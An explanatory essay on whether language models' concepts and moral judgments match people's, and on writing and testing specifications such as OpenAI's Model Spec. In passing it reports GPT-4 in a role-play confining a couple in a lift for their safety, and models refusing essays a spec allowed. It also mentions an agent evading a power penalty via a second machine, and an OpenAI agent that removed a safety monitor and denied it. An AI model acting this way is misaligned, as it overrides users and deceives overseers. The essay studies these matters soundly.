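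The best of 21 models had an average correlation of about 0.38 with people, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. In the other experiment, which used 235 abstract words and different kinds of answer, the best models reached about 0.37 and people reached 0.92. Larger models did not reliably do better. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer inner states than people did, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Another model sorted the answers, but the correlations barely changed when two of the researchers re-sorted a sample by hand.

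The same models did much better when the researchers asked them directly how strongly they related a word to emotion, morality, colour and 11 other qualities. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against a ceiling of 0.87. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's, and *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found the same, though the effect of size was stronger for some qualities than others.

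The models seem to represent that a word has to do with feelings but don't mention feelings when they describe it freely. Chlapanis and colleagues found some support for this in two small Gemma models, where individual features correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings of most qualities. Amplifying a feature related to social matters raised the share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points.

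This matters for specifications because developers may ask a model to elaborate on a word like "honest", and the result depends on what the model includes without being asked. It may list synonyms such as "truthful" but omit how a patient would feel on discovering that a summary had hidden a side effect. The developers could ask about that directly, but only if they thought of it themselves.

### Moral concepts

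*Moral foundations theory* divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these five concerns in 14 open models. They ran short moral scenarios through each model. For each concern, they subtracted the average vector for other scenarios from the average for scenarios about that concern. They then measured how far the vectors for Reddit posts lay along the resulting direction.

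In all seven models trained only to predict text, the direction for each of the five concerns separated posts that people had labelled with that concern from a comparison baseline. Instruction tuning strengthened some of these separations and weakened others. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, steering the model along the direction also steadily raised or lowered its scores for that concern on a moral questionnaire.

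This is good evidence that a model can learn some of the distinctions people draw between moral concerns just from predicting text, but weaker evidence that the model's distinctions fall in the same places as people's. Even at the layer where the average gap between the two sets of posts was largest, it was between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations, which means many posts must have fallen on the wrong side of any line between the sets.

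*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' verdicts on 500 short cases from a well-known ethics test, along with the reasons they gave. Three people from a group of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority's verdict in 88% to 89% of cases, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

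For ordinary wrongdoing, people and models could choose one or more of ten reasons, such as harm, dishonesty or a broken promise. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers as the number of reasons they shared divided by the total number of different reasons in the two answers. If one person chooses harm and dishonesty and another chooses only harm, the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models.

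People's reasons therefore also differed a good deal from one another's, and the models' reasons were only a little further away. The models differed from people in a consistent direction, which is clearer evidence of a mismatch. In one case, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth refuses because "I stole this car". Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the cases about duties, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The leading models also mentioned broken promises much less often than people did.

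Such differences could matter in new cases. Someone who objects to a slanted summary because it breaks the reader's trust will object even if nobody is harmed, but a system that flags only harm will not flag it. However, Machidon and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The five annotators also shared a broadly Central European background.

A model's stated values are an equally uncertain guide to what it will choose. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and benevolence. They then presented dilemmas from Reddit with four possible actions, each reflecting a different value. The values the models endorsed correlated only weakly with the values behind their choices, at about 0.3, compared with about 0.4 for people.

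Each correlation compares only ten values, so the difference between 0.3 and 0.4 means little. The result is mainly a reason not to judge people or models by a questionnaire. Choosing from four written options is also not much like taking action.

### Why the results differ

Some studies examine a model's vectors and others its answers, and the two can give very different scores for the same model. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser et al., 2025) tested both in 32 small and medium-sized language models, using 2,539 questions of the form "Is 'rat' or 'meow' closer in meaning to 'cat'?" The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. In Llama 3.2 1B, the word with the closer vector was the majority's choice 80% of the time, but the model's written answers matched the majority only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. In Llama 3.1 8B, both figures were 82%.

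A small model can thus contain information it doesn't use when answering. The figures for vectors somewhat overstate the match, though, because they come from whichever layer matched people best. A good average can also hide consistent mistakes. For example, most people chose "meow" as closer to "cat", while every model without instruction tuning chose "rat".

Researchers also get different results depending on whether they compare averages or individual answers. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with people's average choices. But the correlation between any two people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while any two models were almost identical. If half of a company's customers want caution above all and the other half want adventure, a model that always balances the two will match the average customer but please hardly anyone. The ceilings for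 abstract words are also averages. They measure how well one group of people predicts another, and a single person would probably score lower.

A model can rate individual items much as people do but differ more from them in how it relates those items to one another. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4's ratings of sentences typically had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 with people's. The match was substantially worse when the researchers compared which sentences GPT-4 and people treated as alike, and it was well below the match between people.

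The choice of cases may matter most for alignment. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between people's and GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words, or even a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. The table shows the average ratings for three pairs of original and changed scenarios, with negative numbers for immoral actions.

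| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Copying a classmate's answers in an exam | −2.24 | −3.80 |
| Copying a classmate's notes about an exam | −1.27 | −2.37 |

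Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to similar wording and not to similar meaning. That seems too strong, since GPT-4o-mini did respond to the change from answers to notes. GPT-4o-mini is also small and old, and current models might well respond to the mosquito. But the original scenarios could not have exposed the problem, because in familiar cases wording and meaning lead to the same verdict.

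People and models also respond differently to more realistic changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then added a detail that might change the verdict. For example, someone who wouldn't smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Most responded more strongly to a reminder of the good consequences than to emotional details or family ties. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family ties had the largest effect and consequences the smallest.

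A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond as they did when the details changed. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65% of the originals, while OpenHermes, an older open model, matched them on only 35%. But OpenHermes's responses to added emotion and added consequences correlated more strongly with people's (0.61 and 0.52) than GPT-4o-mini's did (0.50 and 0.40). These figures are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas, but they show why developers need to test changes to a case as well as the case itself.

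### Agreement when a system searches for high scores

These experiments all use cases that researchers wrote or collected, so none tests whether a model's concept still matches people's on outputs that another system found by searching hard for high ratings from the model. Training a system on a model's ratings involves such a search, as does generating many drafts and keeping the one the model rates highest.

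Suppose a model's honesty ratings match people's for 999 out of 1,000 summaries, but it gives its highest rating to the remaining one, which is misleading. A test on 500 random summaries has a 61% chance of including no such case, since 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. If a system writes 5,000 drafts and submits the one with the highest rating, the chance that it submits a misleading summary is over 99%. The model's concept is the same both times, but choosing the highest-rated draft selects for the rare cases where the concept is wrong.

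Muttenthaler and colleagues came closest to such a test when they tried their retrained image models on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that image models tend to misclassify and people find easier. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, so learning human similarity judgments helped with some difficult cases. But the collection is fixed, and a system that searched for new pictures might find others that fool the retrained models.

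Researchers could run a similar test for honesty. One system would revise summaries of drug trials until a model rated them as highly honest, and people who had read the full trials would then say whether they agreed. Researchers would need to repeat this with more drafts and more rounds of revision, because people might agree with the model's ratings after ten revisions but not after ten thousand.

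## What a specification must settle beyond its wording

Even if a model passed such a test, and its honesty ratings agreed with people's after thousands of revisions, people would still come across kinds of summary they had never judged. The model would then have no human verdict to match. Somebody would have to decide what "honest" means for those summaries, and that decision can be a value judgment.

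### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

The diamond maximizer faces a simple version of this problem when it discovers nuclei and rebinds its utility function to the new model. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons, which make it slightly heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. The agent can know all of this and still not know whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because its old goal was defined without reference to neutrons.

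The Arbital article on ontology identification compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning a being we should care about a great deal. Chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture as ours, but with smaller frontal cortexes, and chimpanzees lack recursive language, the ability to nest phrases inside one another. Even if nobody disputed these facts, we could redefine "person" in terms of mental abilities in more than one way. A definition that requires recursive language excludes chimpanzees, while one that requires only planning and empathy may include them, though both include a typical adult and exclude a rock. Anyone who presented either definition as a technical clarification would be making a moral decision, perhaps without noticing.

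The article suggests that part of the problem may be separable from such decisions. An agent could first apply "carbon" to ordinary carbon-12, which the word clearly covers, and treat the other isotopes as doubtful cases to ask about.

### When a concept splinters

In *“Generalised” models*, a set of slides from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong considers how a system could extend moral categories automatically. Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases where a finer model replaces a coarse one, so that one situation in the old model corresponds to many in the new. For example, the ideal gas law describes a gas by a few quantities such as pressure and temperature, while a later model tracks individual atoms. Features that always occurred together in the coarse model can occur separately in the finer one, and it is then not obvious how to extend a concept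 that relied on all of them.

In a toy example of Yudkowsky's, factory workers sort blue, furry eggs containing vanadium from red, smooth cubes containing palladium. A red, furry egg containing vanadium belongs with the blue eggs if the purpose of the sorting is to collect vanadium, but not if it is to collect blue things. The workers' past sorting fits both purposes.

Armstrong also gives the example of a Croatian who was a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. Before Yugoslavia broke up, these loyalties seldom required different choices. Afterward they did, and even very strong convictions might not have determined which loyalty came first.

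AI safety researchers have tried, for example, to limit a system's power by penalising it for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals. A change in that ability usually indicates a change in power. But an agent could leave its own abilities unchanged and build a second machine to act for it. The developers then have to decide whether "power" includes what the second machine can do.

*Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending a concept from typical situations to unusual ones. As in the choice between plus and quus, several rules fit all the past cases. Nobody wants quus, but sensible people could want different extensions of "power" or "person", so more examples of ordinary usage won't settle the choice.

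### Four ways to decide

People's concepts of honesty could also diverge. Suppose a system writes a separate summary of a drug trial for each of a million patients. Every summary contains all the important facts, but the system uses each patient's past conversations to choose the order and emphasis that will reassure them most. Human writers have never been able to do this at that scale, so people have had little reason to decide whether it is honest.

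Developers could fix a definition in advance, such as "no false statements, and every serious side effect included". Whoever wrote the definition is then the arbiter. An advantage is that others can predict and check how it applies. But the tailored summaries meet this definition only because its writers didn't think about emphasis.

The system could instead infer what the requester was trying to achieve. If the aim was to help patients make good decisions, the system might reject the tailoring. But this makes the system the judge of what the requester meant, and it may supply an intention where the requester had none. Even a correctly inferred intention may be bad, as with the executive who wanted to leave out the side effects.

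A system that asks for clarification lets a person decide, usually the user. People are often the best authority on what they want, but they may not understand the case, and their answer can depend on how the system describes it. Answering also takes time, and the person who answers may not bear the consequences.

The last option is to appeal to what people would decide if they knew more and had thought for longer. This deals with ignorance better than asking them does, but nobody can consult these better-informed people, so in practice whoever predicts their decision makes it. If the system makes the prediction, it is inferring intent again, and the requester has less power to object because the system can attribute any objection to a lack of reflection.

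### Instructions as evidence

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, combines all four. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arguing that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret their specific instructions. On this view, an instruction is important evidence of what a person wants, but other evidence can affect how a model should read it.

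Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on using past conversations and memories as evidence. OpenAI limits what a model may conclude from them. By default, the model should approach questions objectively and give a one-sided answer only if the user asks for one, not just because it predicts the user would like one. This counts against the tailored summaries, though a developer could argue that emphasis isn't the same as taking a side.

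Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new version on the balance OpenAI wants between literal compliance and guessing at intent. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat the predicted regret as the user's decision. Idealised judgment can therefore give the model a reason to raise a question, but not to overrule the user. When a request is ambiguous, the model should try to satisfy both readings.

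OpenAI also ranks the people who can give instructions. It sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This ranking, the *chain of command*, determines whose instruction prevails in a conflict. The model still has to work out what each instruction means, and OpenAI says the model should interpret the Spec's own instructions the same way.

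Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples are too easy, because their answers would be clear anyway. An example can't teach a model whether to read an instruction literally or by its purpose if both readings give the same answer. The vault labels had the same weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

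### Searching for cases that divide models

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found hard cases for an earlier version of the Spec by looking for requests on which models disagreed. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats.

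Twelve models answered the requests. The researchers had a model score how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly in favour), and measured disagreement by

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2),

where SD is the standard deviation. They counted a score of 1.5 or more as high. A request reaches 1.5 if, for example, six models score 6 on one value and the other six score 3. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 substantially divided most of the models.

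To see whether the Spec was partly responsible, Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models, including one of the judges, complied with it. On 1,000 random requests, all five answers passed 76.1% of the time and all five failed 1.1% of the time. On 1,000 requests that strongly divided the five models, all five passed 17.9% of the time and all five failed 5.1% of the time. The drop in unanimous passes is unsurprising, because more varied answers make it more likely that at least one fails. The rise in unanimous failures is more informative, because if five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies every principle. In some cases, models that helped violated a safety principle, and models that refused violated the principle of assuming that users have good intentions.

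In other cases, the Spec was too loose. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. The judges passed every response, although some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing more.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same verdict on about 68% to 77% of answers, depending on the pair. Their overall agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the Spec, not to oversights.

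Models differ in training and ability, so disagreement between them doesn't by itself prove that the wording is at fault. A search for disagreement can also miss problems, because models may agree even when the wording is unclear. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec at the time required them to present any viewpoint on request.

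### Borrowing from the law

Courts have long had to apply vague wording to cases that its authors didn't foresee. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that courts have accepted methods of interpretation, earlier rulings to follow, and records of what lawmakers discussed. Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, has no comparable safeguards.

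He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

One remedy is to tell every judge to interpret a rule in the same way. The researchers tried 12 strategies based on legal practice, including a narrow one that keeps to the text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. Without guidance, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average. On the five rules that divided the judges most, a common strategy usually reduced disagreement, but which strategies helped depended on the rule.

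A broad reading can also be dangerous. In one dialogue, GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, a couple who seemed unaware of it asked for the lobby. GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and keep them inside for their own safety.

The other remedy is to reword the rule. He and colleagues had one model apply a rule in all 12 ways, and measured the disagreement by the entropy of its verdicts,

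H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of readings that give each verdict. An even split scores 1 bit, an 11-to-1 split scores 0.41 and full agreement scores 0. A second model then proposed new wordings that would lower the score. The table shows the results on 5,000 new conversations, with the rules shortened.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
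| Respect privacy and other rights | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first rule suggests why agreement can rise so sharply. A pancake recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so readers can reasonably disagree about whether it meets the original rule, but it plainly meets the revised one. Seven people checked the revisions, and for each one in the table, most saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet if a user praises torture and the model changes the subject, its reply meets the revised rule and arguably breaks the original.

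He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. A rule that every answer must start with a capital letter would produce almost perfect agreement. Someone has to compare each new wording with the rule's purpose, because the entropy score doesn't measure whether the two match.

### Getting models to ask

A model that is unsure what a rule or request means could ask the person who wrote it. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a user who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays at once from the user's current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

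Researchers tested whether asking questions helps a model identify a person's goals, using 500 planning puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks or directing rovers. In each puzzle, a person had several goals but had told a robot only some of them. The model saw the goals the robot had been told and the person's plan, which was based on mistaken beliefs about the starting position. It then had to name all the person's goals. In a second experiment, the model could first question another model, DeepSeek, which knew the goals and played the person.

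Asking questions had mixed results. On the block puzzles, Gemma 4 26B named exactly the right goals 11–13% of the time without questions and 42–47% with them, depending on the prompt. On the rover puzzles, Qwen3.5 27B's rate fell from 43–52% to 32–37%. After asking questions, both models more often added goals that the person didn't have. With one pair of prompts, the average share of Qwen's answers containing an invented goal rose from 11% to 36%.

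DeepSeek was an unreliable stand-in for a person. It sometimes gave false information and sometimes just listed the goals, so we can learn little from the experiment about how well the models would do with real users. None of the models asked a question without being told to. But they were instructed to name the goals in that experiment, so their failure to ask is weak evidence about ordinary conversation.

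In these puzzles, the person already had goals before the model asked about them. When a concept splinters, the person may not form a view until asked. The system then has some influence over the answer, so it should at least describe the main options and their consequences evenly.

### "Do not deceive users"

Suppose a patient asks the chatbot on a drug company's website how a drug did in its trial. The chatbot answers that 70 of 100 patients improved. That is true, but the answer omits that four patients developed liver damage. The developers' rule is "do not deceive users". The table shows whether this answer breaks the rule in three situations, under three readings of "deceive".

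| Why the answer omits the liver damage | Making a false statement | Leaving a false impression | Trying to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company told the chatbot to hide it | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The chatbot misjudged it as unimportant | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The patient knew about it and asked only about benefits | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The first reading is the easiest to apply, since a judge needs only the answer and the trial results, but it permits the omission that patients would resent most. The second protects patients better, but almost any short answer will give somebody a false impression. Developers would have to limit it, perhaps to impressions that a typical reader would form and that could affect an important decision. The third reading fits how people usually blame one another for deception, but it depends on the chatbot's aims, and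 researchers disagree about whether a model has intentions. In the first situation, a judge could rely on the company's instructions instead.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar disagreement between two of their judges. A parent with religious objections to evolution and climate science asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left both out but still prepared the children for college. One of the OpenAI models supplied a detailed outline without them. OpenAI's o3 judged that the outline complied with the Spec because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it didn't comply, because deliberately omitting well-established theories made it less accurate.

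Applying "do not deceive users" to this case also requires deciding who counts as a "user", which no definition of "deceive" can settle. The parent requested the omission and knows about it, so the outline doesn't deceive the parent on any of the three readings. But the children may end up with a false picture of science, and the rule protects them only if they count as users.

### What developers need to write down

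Developers often illustrate a rule like this with obvious violations, such as a chatbot inventing a trial result to sell a drug. All three readings forbid that, so adding more examples of this kind wouldn't settle how to treat omissions. A specification needs *anchoring examples* that separate the plausible readings. The first two situations in the table would make a good pair, because the chatbot gives the same answer in both and the third reading treats them differently. Each example should include a verdict and a reason, so that a model can apply the reason to cases that look different on the surface.

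The examples won't cover every new case, so the developers also need to state how to interpret the rule. For the drug company's chatbot, they might write: "Judge an answer by what a typical patient would believe after reading it, if that belief could affect their treatment." They could add that when two readings conflict and a mistake would be hard to undo, the chatbot should ask the patient what they need to know or include the disputed fact.

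The specification should name who decides cases that the rule of interpretation leaves open. The drug company is a poor choice because it benefits from lenient verdicts, and so is the model whose answers are in question. A panel that included patients and doctors would be better placed to decide which side effects matter. If it published its decisions and reasons, they could serve as precedents and new anchoring examples. It should also review any rewording meant to make judges agree, in case the change weakens the rule.

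The developers then need to test how the model interprets all this. The panel could decide a fresh set of cases, including some chosen because several models disagree on them, and the developers could compare the model's verdicts with the panel's. They would also have to put the model in the chatbot's position and see what it writes, because a model can judge an omission correctly and still make it. Constantin notes that, a week before publishing the new Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. If the model or its successor fails these tests, the developers can change the wording or the training, but only the panel should change the verdicts.
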